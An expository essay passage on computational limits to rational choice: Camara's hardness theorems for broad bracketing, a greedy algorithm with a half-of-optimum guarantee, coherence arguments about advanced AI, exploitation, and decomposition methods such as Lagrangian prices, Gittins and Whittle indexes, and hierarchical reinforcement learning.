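Theorem 3, as Camara stated it in 2021, seems too strong. If decisions are arranged in a square grid and each interacts only with its neighbours above, below, left and right, the graph of interactions can be drawn without any lines crossing, so its Hadwiger number is at most 4. The theorem therefore implies that finding the best combination is tractable on a grid of any size. But MAX 2-SAT is NP-hard even when every clause joins two neighbours on a grid. If the agent's utility is the sum of the products of neighbouring payments, slices of probability can turn those clauses into a menu, much as they did for the fruit. Theorem 3 would then give a polynomial-time method, with advice, for an NP-hard problem, which most theorists think is impossible.

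Computer scientists usually measure sparsity by treewidth, which is one less than the size of the largest bracket that dynamic bracketing needs when it takes the decisions in the best order. The treewidth of a square grid equals its side length, so it grows with the square root of n, much faster than log n. Several NP-hard problems can be solved in polynomial time when treewidth grows only logarithmically, and *Induced subgraphs and tree decompositions* (2023) identifies a family of graphs whose treewidth grows this slowly. According to *Branch and Tree Decomposition Techniques for Discrete Optimization*, decomposition methods have worked well in practice on problems such as planning a salesman's route and assigning radio frequencies.

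Camara knew of these methods and regarded treewidth as a stricter requirement than the Hadwiger number. The grid suggests that the stricter requirement is necessary, but it doesn't affect Theorem 2, which only identifies agents that cannot be both rational and tractable. If Theorem 3 fails, there are more such agents than Camara thought. Camara has since revised the paper, and Ke and Zhang say the 2025 version characterises a model of dynamic bracketing.

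### The unproved assumptions

Theorem 1 assumes that P ≠ NP, which nobody had proved or disproved as of early December 2026. Most experts expect it to be true, as did 88% of theoretical computer scientists in a 2018 poll that Camara cites.

A proof that P ≠ NP would remove the assumption from Theorem 1 but not from Theorem 2, which needs a stronger conjecture called the non-uniform exponential time hypothesis. According to this conjecture, no algorithm can solve 3-SAT in less than exponential time, even with advice. (3-SAT asks whether a list of clauses with three conditions each can all hold at once.)

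Theorem 2 needs the stronger conjecture because the Hadwiger number can grow faster than the logarithm of n and still be very small compared with n. Camara proves that an agent that always found the best combination could solve any MAX 2-SAT problem with d variables, where d is the Hadwiger number. Suppose d is the square of log₂ n. Then n is 2^√d, and a running time polynomial in n is roughly 2^(c√d) for some constant c. This is less than exponential in d but more than polynomial. The stronger conjecture rules out such a running time, whereas P ≠ NP rules out only polynomial ones.

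If P equals NP, almost any agent that can compute its own utility quickly could also find the best combination of choices in polynomial time, though the algorithm might still be too slow to use.

### What the theorems leave open

The theorems concern what happens as the number of decisions grows without limit, so they don't apply to any particular menu. Camara points out that an algorithm can memorise the best choice from each menu on any finite list and use another method for the rest. Memorising doesn't scale, but it shows that intractability is a property of an agent's behaviour across all menus and doesn't prevent the agent from choosing well on the menus it actually meets.

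Theorem 1 is a weak explanation for the narrow bracketing seen in laboratories, although Camara presents it as a foundation for those results. Tversky and Kahneman's pair of decisions has four combinations, and Ellis and Freeman's shopping problem has 143, so a person with pencil and paper could check them all. At most, the theorem could explain why people have a general habit of deciding separately, but not why they keep to it when the problem is small.

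Even large problems can be easy if the agent can adjust its choices smoothly. The insurer must accept or reject each contract as a whole. If it could take any fraction of each contract, its expected utility would be a concave function of those fractions, because it is averse to risk. Any local maximum of a concave function is also a global maximum, so standard algorithms can start anywhere and get as close to the best combination as the insurer likes in polynomial time. The firm whose projects share staff also has a concave problem. Every pair of its projects interacts, so its Hadwiger number is as large as it can be, but the firm can still find the best effort levels quickly if it can set effort to any value. Joint optimisation is also easy on a product menu of sure payments, where an agent that always wants more of everything only has to take the highest payment in each decision.

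These cases don't contradict the theorems, because a rational agent in Camara's sense must choose the best option from every product menu, including all-or-nothing gambles. An economist might reply that the agent only faces the easy menus. Camara thinks economists should check this for each model they use, but also asks why anyone would trust an agent to optimise on some menus when it is known to fail on others. But a computer program can test whether a problem is concave in a way it recognises and, if so, use a method that is proven to work, so its failures on all-or-nothing gambles would be no reason to doubt its results on those problems.

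A common objection to complexity theory is that it judges an algorithm by its worst case. In response, Camara considers an algorithm that takes a minute on 99% of problems and a year on the rest. An agent without a year to spare could run it for a minute and settle for a worse option if the algorithm had not finished. Camara accepts that this may be perfectly reasonable, but standard theory requires a rational agent to choose the best option every time, and this agent does not. Camara concludes that the objection is to the definition of rationality, not tractability.

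That reply defends the theorems but makes them less useful as a case for narrow bracketing. An agent that finds the best combination 99% of the time is taking interactions into account. It fails Camara's test only because its choices don't fit any utility function exactly, and Camara also proves that a limited agent can sometimes achieve its own goals better by giving up that exact fit. Bounded optimality doesn't require an exact fit. By that standard, the theorems rule out perfect broad bracketing for most agents but give no reason to prefer narrow bracketing to an imperfect joint search.

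How well an imperfect search can do depends on how often hard cases come up, which the theorems don't address. Complexity theory can also help identify which cases of a problem are harder. *Decision-Making when Computational Complexity Drives Uncertainty* (Bossaerts, 2026) reports that people's performance and effort seem to vary with this difficulty. But people don't appear to decide in advance how much effort a hard choice deserves, and early brain signals don't correlate with how hard the case turns out to be.

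## When a limited agent does better by not maximising any utility function

Camara proves that, for many objectives, an imperfect search can guarantee an agent at least half of the best possible payoff on every product menu, even the hardest, if the agent is willing to make choices that fit no utility function exactly. An agent that insists on fitting one exactly may secure almost nothing.

This result, Theorem 4, compares two agents that have the same objective, such as the expected square root of total income, and must choose in polynomial time. One is coherent, meaning rational in Camara's sense, though the utility function that its choices fit need not be its true objective. The other tries to do well by the objective, whether or not its choices are coherent. Camara scores each agent by its worst-case share, the lowest ratio of what it gets to the best it could have got, over all product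 menus with n decisions. For this ratio to make sense, getting nothing counts as zero and no outcome is worse. For many objectives, the worst-case share of every coherent agent falls towards zero as n grows, while some incoherent agent always gets at least half of the best it could have got.

The claim about coherent agents depends on another unproved conjecture, that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve 3-SAT even with stored advice of polynomial length. This conjecture is stronger than P ≠ NP but weaker than the one behind Theorem 2. The guarantee of half does not depend on any unproved conjecture.

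### Looking back at earlier choices

The incoherent agent uses a greedy algorithm, which generalises one that Johnson published in 1974 for satisfying logical clauses. It works as follows:

1. In the first decision, choose the option with the highest expected value, as if every other decision will pay nothing.
2. In the second, choose the option that gives the highest expected value together with the first choice, as if every later decision will pay nothing.
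3. Continue in this way, always counting the choices already made and treating the later ones as zero.

A narrow bracketer ignores both earlier and later choices, whereas a greedy agent ignores only the later ones. Both evaluate each option once. The greedy agent's only extra work is keeping a running total, for each scenario, of the payoffs from its choices so far.

In Camara's example, a person who can eat only one piece of fruit chooses one ticket for an apple and one for a pear. Each can be a ticket that wins on heads or one that wins on tails, and the same coin toss decides both. A narrow bracketer sees a 50% chance of fruit whether a ticket is for heads or tails, so it may well choose heads both times and have only a 50% chance of eating. Suppose the greedy agent also starts with heads for the apple. A heads ticket for the pear would leave its chance of eating at 50%, but a tails ticket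 would raise it to 100%, so it chooses tails.

The greedy algorithm also helps the firm whose projects share staff. With twelve projects and t = 0.1, it gives the first project an effort of 1, the second 0.9, the third 0.81 and so on, because each new project competes for staff with the earlier ones. The total value is about 2.42, slightly more than the firm gets by splitting the projects into two groups of six. With ten effort levels, the greedy algorithm takes 120 evaluations, while the two groups took two million. At 1p per evaluation, the greedy firm is left with about £2,420, compared with £1,475 for the best grouping.

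With 1,001 projects and t = 0.01, where the narrow bracketer lost about 4,500, the greedy agent gains about 25 out of a possible 45. It falls short because it gives identical projects different amounts of effort. The first gets full effort, the 70th about half, and the last almost none.

### Why the greedy agent gets at least half

The guarantee requires that a higher payment never makes the agent worse off, and that its objective has diminishing returns. An extra payment from one decision must never be worth more because other decisions have paid more. If v is the objective, this means that

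v(x + e) − v(x) ≥ v(x + y + e) − v(x + y),

where x is what the agent already has, e is the extra payment and y is what the other decisions pay. (Camara states the condition for any pair of outcomes, which taken literally would allow only linear objectives, but the proof uses only this case.) The square root of total income satisfies it, and so does the fruit eater's objective.

To see why this is enough, consider the best total the agent could still reach, just before one of its choices, if it made all its remaining choices perfectly. Taking the greedy option may lower that total, because the best plan might have used a different option, Z, but only by as much as Z would have contributed to the plan, at most. Because returns diminish, Z contributes no more to the full plan than it would have added to the earlier choices alone. The greedy option adds at least that much, since the agent preferred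 it to Z at that point.

Each choice therefore reduces the best reachable total by no more than it adds to the agent's running total. Over all the decisions, the reductions add up to the gap between the best payoff and the agent's, and the additions to the agent's payoff. The gap therefore can't be larger than the agent's payoff, so the agent gets at least half the best payoff.

It may get no more than that. Suppose heads is slightly more likely than tails, and the pear comes only with a heads ticket. A greedy agent that decides about the apple first takes heads, and the pear ticket then adds nothing because the agent already eats on heads. It eats about half the time, but it would have eaten for certain with tails for the apple and heads for the pear. Starting with the pear would have led it to this combination. For this objective, Camara describes a randomised method that guarantees about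 63%.

Without diminishing returns, the greedy agent can do very badly. Suppose it can choose a left shoe or a penny, then a right shoe or a penny, and one shoe alone is worthless. It takes the penny both times. The firm's projects do have diminishing returns, but too much effort can reduce the firm's total, so the guarantee doesn't strictly cover them either.

### How little a coherent agent may get

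For an agent that wants to maximise the expected square root of its total income, Camara's proof builds a menu on which a narrow bracketer does badly. There are n decisions and n + 2 equally likely scenarios. In each decision, the agent chooses between two tickets:

- An "own" ticket pays £1 in one scenario, a different one for each decision.
- A "shared" ticket pays £1 in either of the last two scenarios, which are the same for every decision.

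A narrow bracketer takes every shared ticket, since each is twice as likely to pay. It gets £n in two scenarios and nothing in the others, so its expected utility is 2√n/(n + 2).

The greedy agent also takes a shared ticket in the first decision. In the second, another shared ticket would raise its income from £1 to £2 in two scenarios, adding 2(√2 − 1), or about 0.83, to the sum of its utilities across scenarios. An own ticket would add 1, so the agent takes one in this decision and every later one. This gives it the highest possible expected utility, (n + 1)/(n + 2).

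| Decisions | Narrow bracketer | Greedy agent | Narrow bracketer's share of the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.527 | 0.917 | 57% |
| 100 | 0.196 | 0.990 | 20% |
| 1,000 | 0.063 | 0.999 | 6% |
| 10,000 | 0.020 | 1.000 | 2% |

With 100 decisions, this agent values the narrow bracketer's combination as much as a sure 4p and the greedy combination as much as a sure 98p. The narrow bracketer's choices have an expected income of about £1.96, almost twice that of the greedy choices, so they are not dominated. They are terrible only for an agent that dislikes risk, and a risk-neutral agent would be right to make them.

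Coherent agents that use dynamic bracketing can take some interactions into account, but by Theorem 2 these must be sparse. Camara shows that such an agent always has a large group of decisions, roughly n divided by log n, that don't interact with each other in the utility function its choices reveal. Within that group it chooses like a narrow bracketer, so a menu built from those decisions catches it too. Its guaranteed share therefore shrinks roughly like one over the square root of n. (The log n comes from Theorem 2, so this exact rate seems to need the stronger conjecture, but the share falls to zero under the weaker one as well.)

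For a risk-averse CARA agent, which can bracket narrowly without harm only when its gambles are independent, the share shrinks even faster, like 1/n.

These figures are shares of expected utility on the worst menu, but a narrow bracketer may do well on most of the menus it faces. For the square-root agent, half of the best expected utility corresponds to a quarter of the best certainty equivalent.

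Corollary 3 makes the comparison less dependent on worst cases. For any tractable coherent agent with one of these objectives, Camara constructs an incoherent one that does at least as well on every product menu, does strictly better on some, and still guarantees half. The new agent works out what the coherent agent would choose, runs the greedy algorithm, and chooses whichever result has the higher expected value. This takes little more time than running the two procedures, provided the agent can compute its objective quickly.

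*On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (2026) credits Camara's work with "providing a computational rationale for narrow bracketing". That is fair if the agent has to be coherent, but an agent that only wants good results has no such reason to bracket narrowly, because it can take its earlier choices into account without evaluating any more options. The halfway method in Ellis and Freeman's shopping experiment was the greedy algorithm with two decisions, and almost nobody used it. The algorithm requires remembering earlier choices, so it would not help Lian's narrow thinker, whose selves cannot share what they know.

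### What this does to coherence arguments

Some researchers have argued that advanced AI systems will behave as expected-utility maximisers because any other behaviour would expose them to sure losses. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, sets out a version of this argument inspired by Stephen Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky. An agent behaves as if it maximised expected utility if its preferences satisfy four axioms:

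- Completeness: it can compare any two prospects.
- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C when the chance of A is high enough.
- Independence: a preference for A over B survives when both come with the same chance of getting C instead.

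The argument is that an agent that breaks any of these axioms will accept a series of trades that leaves it worse off for certain. Developers will work hard to make advanced AI competent, and competent systems don't accept such trades, so advanced AI will satisfy the axioms.

Bales rejects the argument, partly because nobody has shown that breaking continuity leads to a sure loss. The closest argument shows only that some agents would pay a penny to avoid an arbitrarily small risk. Continuity is the axiom that the greedy algorithm breaks. According to Camara, the algorithm's choices reveal preferences ordered like words in a dictionary, with the first decision always taking priority over the second. The agent in Corollary 3 breaks a more basic requirement, the weak axiom of revealed preference, because the utility function it appears to maximise changes from menu to menu.

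An agent can satisfy all four axioms and still be certain to lose money. In the earlier pair of coin flips, with sure alternatives of 26 and 145, the square-root agent that bracketed narrowly lost 19 for certain. It satisfied the axioms because its choices maximise the expected value of √x₁ + √x₂, and the axioms don't require an agent to treat a pound from one source as equal to a pound from another.

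The greedy agent can also choose the dominated combination. If it starts with the decision that offers a sure 26, it takes that sum and then the second flip, because it values the two together at 172, more than a sure total of 171. This still gives it 94% of the best available expected utility. If it makes the decisions in the reverse order, it chooses both flips, which is the best combination.

Avoiding dominated combinations is thus a poor test of how well an agent is doing. When only total income matters, the test is easy to pass, because the options with the highest expected payments never add up to a dominated combination. But an agent that always chose those options would end up with the 4p combination when 98p was available. For the fruit eater, who either eats or doesn't, a higher chance of eating dominates a lower one, so every combination short of the best is dominated. Always passing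 the test would then mean solving MAX 2-SAT, which no tractable agent can do if P ≠ NP.

### Is an unfindable improvement a mistake?

A defender of limited agents can reply that choosing a dominated combination is a mistake only if finding the better one would have cost the agent less than it lost. In a passage that the philosopher Ian Hacking took up, Savage noted that someone who bets on a remote digit of π must compute that digit to comply fully with his theory, even if the computation would cost more than the prize. *Logical Induction* (2016) recounts that Hacking, and later Ellery Eells, wanted to weaken the usual tests, hoping that agents that are only approximately inexploitable would still reason well.

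*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) develops a standard of this kind. If limited agents can't predict the digits of π better than chance, it is rational for them to choose as though the digits were random. To meet the standard, agents must learn, over many decisions, to solve such problems approximately as well as possible, but they don't have to get each one right.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) uses Camara's results against coherence arguments. With most utility functions, a limited agent can only approximately maximise its utility. If it insists on satisfying the coherence axioms instead, it may be unable to achieve its original goals even approximately.

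The reply is sound, but "could have found" is ambiguous. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) points out that someone may be able to compute an answer without knowing it, either because they don't know a suitable algorithm or because they don't realise that an algorithm they know would work. This may have been the problem for Ellis and Freeman's shoppers, who only had to compare prices. They would still fall short of bounded optimality, because they could have run a better program, but they would meet a standard based only on what they knew how to do.

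A defender of expected utility can answer that the ideal still determines which procedures are better, even if no agent can meet it. The greedy agent beats the narrow bracketer only when they are judged by expected utility, and the agent in Corollary 3 calculates the expected utility of two combinations before choosing between them. Bales also allows that advanced AI might approximate an expected-utility maximiser, especially in common situations or where exploitation is likely. *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon* (2025) supports a mathematical version of this idea by linking the size of an agent's departures from the axioms to how closely an ideal objective matches the agent's actual one. When the departures are small, maximising the ideal objective comes close to maximising the actual one.

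That answer successfully defends the ideal as a measure of performance, but it doesn't support the prediction that capable agents will behave like expected-utility maximisers. A guarantee of half still allows large departures from maximising behaviour. An observer who knew the greedy agent's objective could calculate a minimum payoff, but to predict its choices they would also need to know its procedure, including the order of its decisions. Theorem 4 also assumes that the agent already has an objective, so it can't be used to show that advanced agents must act as though they had one, which is what coherence arguments were supposed to show.

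### Does hardness protect the agent from exploitation?

When a problem arises naturally, an exploiter with computing power similar to the agent's will find it just as hard to search for the better combination. But exploiters can also design the problems they offer.

Computational hardness does not protect narrow bracketers, because an exploiter can write down the menu of own and shared tickets without searching. A greedy agent is also vulnerable to small traps, such as the two coin flips, if an exploiter knows the order in which it decides. It could avoid that trap by running the algorithm in both orders and keeping the better result, which takes twice as many evaluations. On any menu that meets the conditions for the guarantee, no exploiter can push the greedy agent below half of the best expected utility available.

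An exploiter can exploit even an agent that searches well by starting from a solution and building the problem around it. With the fruit tickets, the exploiter secretly decides whether each of many variables is true or false, then writes a long list of clauses that all hold under those values. It gives each clause three conditions, because a fast algorithm could find a solution if every clause had only two. It then turns the clauses into tickets using Camara's method. The exploiter knows a set of tickets that gives fruit in every scenario, while the agent sees only the menu. The exploiter can then offer to buy the menu for slightly more than the agent expects to get from it.

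The exploiter has to choose the clauses carefully to hide the solution. Suppose it draws each clause at random from those that hold under the secret values. Seven of the eight ways of assigning "true" and "false" to a clause's three conditions are allowed, and four of those seven give any particular variable its secret value. If the list is long enough, the correct ticket for each variable will pay in more scenarios than the other one, so even a narrow bracketer will find the whole solution. To avoid such clues, the exploiter needs a reliable way to produce hard problems together with their answers. P ≠ NP is not known to be enough for that, because it implies only that some hard problems exist. Cryptographers rely on a stronger unproved assumption, that some calculations are easy to do but hard to reverse.

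Even a well-hidden solution may not be worth much. If the fruit eater chose tickets at random, each clause would have a one-in-eight chance of failing, because all three of its conditions would have to fail. The agent can get fruit in about seven-eighths of the scenarios without any search, so the hidden solution is worth the remaining eighth at most. The exploiter would gain more from a problem where approximate solutions are worth little, such as the holding company whose profits depend on a lorry route, if the seller already knew whether the route existed. An agent can protect itself by distrusting complicated offers from anyone who could have designed them.

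Remembering earlier choices is another defence that takes little computation. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* cites Elliott Thornley's argument that an agent that cannot compare all its options can still avoid a series of losing trades just by refusing any offer it likes less than something it has already turned down.

Bales doubts that full immunity to exploitation would be worth the effort. An exploiter must know the agent's preferences, want to take advantage of them and be able to make the right offers, which may be easier if it can read an AI system's source code. Company boards often decide by majority vote, which can violate transitivity, yet they survive in competitive markets. The effort needed to satisfy the axioms could instead go into better knowledge of, say, financial markets. Unlike satisfying the axioms, that would also protect the agent against people who know more than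 it does. The exploiter with a planted solution has this kind of advantage, since it relies on knowing the answer rather than on any inconsistency in the agent's preferences.

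## Splitting a problem without ignoring its interactions

The greedy agent outperforms the narrow bracketer because it carries a running total from each decision to the next, but its early choices still ignore later ones. It can correct the early choices by revisiting its decisions using the total, without comparing whole combinations. Many methods for large problems similarly solve the parts separately and pass a small summary between them, such as a total, a price or a score.

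The firm with twelve projects shows how short the summary can be. Each pair of projects reduces the firm's total by t = 0.1 times the product of their efforts, so a project's best effort depends on the other eleven only through their sum. If S is the total effort on all twelve, the others account for S − x, and the best effort for this project is

x = 1 − t(S − x),

which rearranges to

x = (1 − tS)/(1 − t).

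The same formula applies to every project, so S = 12x and x = 1/2.1, or about 0.476. This is the joint optimum, and reaching it requires sharing only one number.

The firm still has to find S. It could announce the current total, let every project adjust to it at once, and repeat, but here that fails. If all twelve projects start at x, they all move to 1 − 1.1x, because t(n − 1) is 1.1. Each round moves them to the other side of 0.476 and 10% further from it. From full effort they go to −0.1, then 1.11, then −0.22. If effort can't be negative, they alternate between 1 and 0 forever, because they all stop work when the staff are overloaded and resume full effort when the staff are idle.

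Averaging each project's new value with its old one solves the problem. Each update then replaces x with 0.5 − 0.05x, so each project's value goes from 1 to 0.45, then 0.4775, then 0.4761.

The firm could also adjust the projects' effort levels one at a time. If they all start at zero, the first pass is the same as the greedy algorithm and gives a total value of 2.42. A second pass raises this to 2.85, compared with a best possible value of 2.86. With ten effort levels for each project, two passes take 240 evaluations. At 1p per evaluation, the firm is left with nearly £2,850, compared with £1,475 for the best grouping.

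### Prices for shared resources

A price can do the same job as a total. Suppose the twelve projects no longer interfere with each other but have to share six units of staff time. Lagrangian decomposition replaces the limit with a price, p, for each unit. Each project then chooses x to maximise

x − x²/2 − px,

so it asks for 1 − p. Together the projects ask for 12(1 − p), which equals six when p is 0.5. Each then uses half a unit, and no other division is better.

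To find the price, a coordinator raises it when the projects ask for too much and lowers it when they ask for too little. Boyd, Xiao and colleagues (2008), in *Notes on Decomposition Methods*, give this rule:

new price = old price + α × (demand − supply).

Tibshirani's *Dual Decomposition* describes each round as broadcasting the price, then gathering the amounts used. With α = 0.05, the price rises from 0 to 0.30, then 0.42, then 0.47. With α = 0.2, it alternates between 0 and 1.2 forever, which is why Boyd and colleagues require a fixed α to be small enough.

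The firm can also use the price to calculate a limit on how much it could gain by searching further. At any price, no division of the staff can be worth more than the projects' combined profits plus the cost of the six units. When p is 0.42, this bound is 4.54. Sharing the staff equally gives 4.50, so the firm knows that more searching can add at most 0.04, even though it hasn't found the right price. The break-even rule for widening a search requires this kind of estimate.

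Alternatively, the coordinator can fix each project's share of the staff, then move staff towards projects where an extra unit is worth more. The budgets in Kőszegi and Matějka's model are fixed shares that the agent rarely revises. Fixed shares keep every interim plan within the staff limit, whereas a price that is still too low can lead to project plans that together need more staff than there are. Boyd and colleagues recommend fixing the shared quantities when there are few of them.

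### All-or-nothing choices

Prices can fail when choices are indivisible. Suppose four hours of staff time are available for these jobs:

- A takes three hours and earns £12.
- B takes two hours and earns £7.
- C takes two hours and earns £7.

The best plan is B and C, which earns £14. But A earns £4 an hour and the others £3.50, so any price low enough to make B and C worthwhile also makes A worthwhile, and the three together need seven hours. A price between £3.50 and £4 makes only A worthwhile, which earns £12. The lowest upper bound that any price gives is £15.50, £1.50 more than the best plan earns.

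This gap matters less when there are many jobs. *Bounding Duality Gap for Separable Problems with Linear Constraints* (Udell and Boyd, 2014) shows that its maximum size depends on the number of shared limits, not the number of jobs. If the jobs share one resource and their values otherwise add up, an agent can find a plan that falls short of the best one by no more than the value of the most valuable job. That shortfall could be most of the total value with three jobs, but it is negligible with a thousand similar ones.

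The agent has to choose carefully among the optimal solutions to the relaxed problem, in which a half-staffed project counts as half done. Suppose a hundred projects each need a full worker and there are 99.5 workers. One optimal solution gives every project 0.995 of a worker and completes none of them. Another completes 99 projects by giving each a full worker and leaving the remaining half for the last project. Udell and Boyd's method finds concentrated solutions like the second one by maximising a randomly chosen linear function over all the optimal solutions to the relaxed problem.

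Similar reasoning helps Camara's insurer, which had about 10³⁰ possible sets of contracts from 100 clients. With ten wildfire scenarios, its expected utility depends only on its total income in each scenario. If it could accept fractions of contracts, it could find the best ten totals quickly. It would never need more than ten fractional contracts. With eleven, it could adjust the fractions without changing any of the totals until one contract was fully accepted or rejected. Rounding the remaining ten changes little if each contract is small compared with the insurer's whole income. In the menus that Camara uses to prove hardness, the number of scenarios grows with the number of clauses, so the list of totals is as long as the problem itself.

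### Scoring each option alone

For some problems, an agent can score each option without considering the others and still choose optimally by always taking the option with the highest score. *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) illustrates this with a search through boxes. The agent can open as many boxes as it likes but keeps the contents of only one. It starts with an open box containing 10 and two closed boxes that each cost 1 to open. Box 1 has a 50% chance of containing 14, and Box 2 has a 20% chance of containing 18. Otherwise, each is empty.

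On its own, box 1 is worth 6 on average and box 2 is worth 2.6, so a narrow bracketer would keep the 10. But the 10 stays available after the agent opens another box, so opening only box 1 is worth 11 on average and opening only box 2 is worth 10.6. Although box 1 is the better choice if the agent opens only one, it is better to open box 2 first and then open box 1 only if box 2 is empty. This is worth 11.4 on average, while the reverse order is worth 11.3.

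The Gittins index gives the right order. A box's index, G, is the sure amount that would make an agent who already had it indifferent to opening the box. For box 1, it solves ½(14 − G) = 1, which gives 12. For box 2, it solves ⅕(18 − G) = 1, which gives 13. An open box's index is the amount inside. The agent always picks the highest index, so it opens box 2 first, stops if it finds 18, and otherwise opens box 1, because 12 is more than 10.

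The same idea applies to projects that yield rewards gradually and whose prospects change as the agent works on them. Each project's index depends on its own current state, not on the other projects. Ten projects, each with ten possible states, have ten billion joint states, but the agent needs only a hundred indexes. *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials* (2015) applies this to medical trials, where the projects are treatments and the agent chooses which to give the next patient.

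Unlike narrow bracketing, the index accounts for the interaction between boxes, which arises because the agent keeps only one prize. It does this by comparing each box with a sure alternative. But the theorem holds only under strict conditions. The agent must work on one project at a time and maximise its expected total reward. Rewards must either be discounted by a constant factor each period or stop when the process ends. The projects' random outcomes must be independent, and a project must not change while it waits. Under these conditions, working on one project affects the others only by delaying them.

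Scully and Terenin call the theorem "rather fragile". It no longer holds if the contents of the boxes are correlated, or if the agent can take a box without opening it and so has to decide what to do with each box as well as which one to pick. But they show that the index often performs very well on problems it doesn't solve exactly.

### Projects that change while they wait

Many projects are restless, meaning they change even while an agent is working on others. Machines wear out, for example, and patients get worse. *The Complexity of Optimal Queueing Network Control* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1994) proves that finding the best plan for restless projects is PSPACE-hard, even if nothing is random. PSPACE is the set of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP, so PSPACE-hardness is stronger evidence of intractability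 than NP-hardness. The paper also proves that a related problem, controlling a network of queues, requires exponential time whether or not P equals NP.

*Markovian restless bandits and index policies* (Niño-Mora, 2023) explains an approximate method that the mathematician Peter Whittle proposed. Suppose the agent can work on M of its N projects in each period. Whittle relaxed this limit so that it has to hold only on average over time. A single price for work then lets the agent plan each project separately, as in the example of the firm's staff. A project's Whittle index in its current state is the price at which working on it and resting it are equally good. Whittle then restored the original limit by having the agent work on the M projects with the highest indexes.

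For example, suppose a mechanic can service one machine a week. Machine A earns £10, £8, £6 and £4 in the four weeks after a service, while machine B earns £20, £14, £13 and £12. Both have just finished their third week since a service. Servicing A would raise next week's earnings by £6, and servicing B would raise them by £8, so B looks more urgent.

A's index is the price, w, at which servicing it every three weeks earns as much per week as servicing it every four:

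(24 − w)/3 = (28 − w)/4.

This gives £12. The same calculation for B gives £11, so the mechanic should service A. Most of B's improvement would disappear after one week.

The method works only if the projects are indexable, meaning that if the agent would rest a project at one price of work, it would also rest it at any higher price. The machines are indexable because their earnings never rise between services. Even then, the index is not always optimal. Weber and Weiss (1990) proved in *On an index policy for restless bandits* that its loss per project tends to zero as the number of projects grows with M/N fixed. Their proof requires that the mix of project states, treated as a smooth flow, settles into the same equilibrium from any starting point. They found a counterexample where this condition fails, but their numerical work suggested that such cases are extremely rare and the losses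 tiny.

The stability condition always holds for identical indexable projects with at most three states, according to *Asymptotically optimal priority policies for indexable and nonindexable restless bandits* (2016), but beyond that people often check it only numerically. *Indexability is Not Enough for Whittle* (2022) reports that designers who use the index often don't check the conditions at all.

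*Restless Bandits with Average Reward* (Hong, Xie and colleagues, 2023) gives a method that doesn't need the condition. The agent simulates a copy of each project, and each copy follows the plan that would be best for a single project if the limit only had to hold on average. The copies are independent, so when there are many of them, their total work is close to the real limit. The agent does what the copies do, as far as the limit allows. This works in a case where the Whittle index keeps losing reward however many projects there are.

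In *Unichain and Aperiodicity are Sufficient for Asymptotic Optimality of Average-Reward Restless Bandits* (2024), the same team needed only two standard conditions on a single project. One of them rules out projects that cycle with a fixed rhythm. Suppose, for example, that every project alternates between busy and quiet weeks and pays only if the agent works on it in a busy week. An agent that can work on half the projects each week can cover every busy week if the busy weeks are staggered, but if they coincide, it can cover only half of them, whatever scoring rule it uses.

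A single score is also less useful when projects share several resources. A project might need few staff but a lot of money, and one priority order doesn't show how to balance the two. Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Achieving an O(1/N) Optimality Gap in Average-Reward Weakly-Coupled MDPs*, therefore drop the priority order. They calculate what fraction of the projects in each state should get each action, and adjust these fractions as the mix of states changes. For identical projects that meet some further conditions, the loss per project shrinks at least as fast as 1/N, where N is the number of projects. Having a hundred times as many projects therefore cuts the guaranteed maximum loss per project to a hundredth, compared with a tenth under earlier guarantees for several resources, which shrank only like 1/√N. *Projection-based Lyapunov method for fully heterogeneous weakly-coupled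 MDPs* (2025) showed that near-optimal results are possible even if all the projects differ.

These guarantees show that a problem thought to be harder than any in NP can still become easier to solve approximately as it grows, though they barely apply to a mechanic with two machines.

### Subtasks and what comes after them

Plans also divide into parts, and the best way to finish one part may depend on the next. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich studied this for programs that learn by trial and error, in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (1999). A programmer divides the task into a hierarchy of subtasks, and the program learns a policy for each, which is a rule for what to do in every situation. Dietterich distinguishes two standards for the result:

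- A hierarchically optimal policy earns the most of all the policies that fit the hierarchy.
- A recursively optimal policy is one in which each subtask's policy is the best for that subtask, given the policies of the smaller subtasks it uses.

In Dietterich's example, a robot has to leave a room by one of two doors and reach a goal in the next room in as few steps as possible. The goal is two steps from the upper door and six from the lower one. Suppose the robot is four steps from the upper door and two from the lower. If its first subtask is only to leave the room, the recursively optimal policy takes the lower door and reaches the goal in eight steps, while the hierarchically optimal policy takes the upper door and reaches it in six.

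Adding a penalty of 2 for leaving by the upper door and 6 for leaving by the lower door is enough to fix the first subtask. The robot then chooses the upper door without any other information about the next room. The problem also can't arise if a subtask can end in only one place, which is why the café in Correa and colleagues' example works well as a subgoal.

A badly chosen end condition for a subtask can do more harm than a detour. Suppose the robot can also walk back into the first room, and its second subtask ends when it either reaches the goal or leaves the second room. From most positions a door is nearer than the goal, so the robot leaves. It then has to start the first subtask again, and it goes back and forth forever, even though it is doing exactly what each subtask's definition rewards.

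Dietterich nevertheless aimed for recursive optimality because a subtask that ignores its context is easier to learn and can be reused. A robot that has learned to leave a room by the nearest door can use that skill on any errand. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) points out that the subtask can include the destination instead. But then the robot has to learn how to leave the room for each destination.

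Finding the right exit charges also takes work. Dietterich describes a method by Dean and Lin that starts with guesses, solves the subtasks, updates the charges from the results and repeats. It eventually reaches a hierarchically optimal policy, but is not always faster than solving the undivided problem. In practice, Dietterich relied on the programmer to set the charges.

### When a short summary is enough

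The parts should share only a few resources, because each resource needs its own price or total. Udell and Boyd's bound on the loss from indivisible choices also grows with the number of shared limits. This number matters, not the number of pairs of decisions that interact. Every pair of the firm's projects interacts, but only through their effect on one total.

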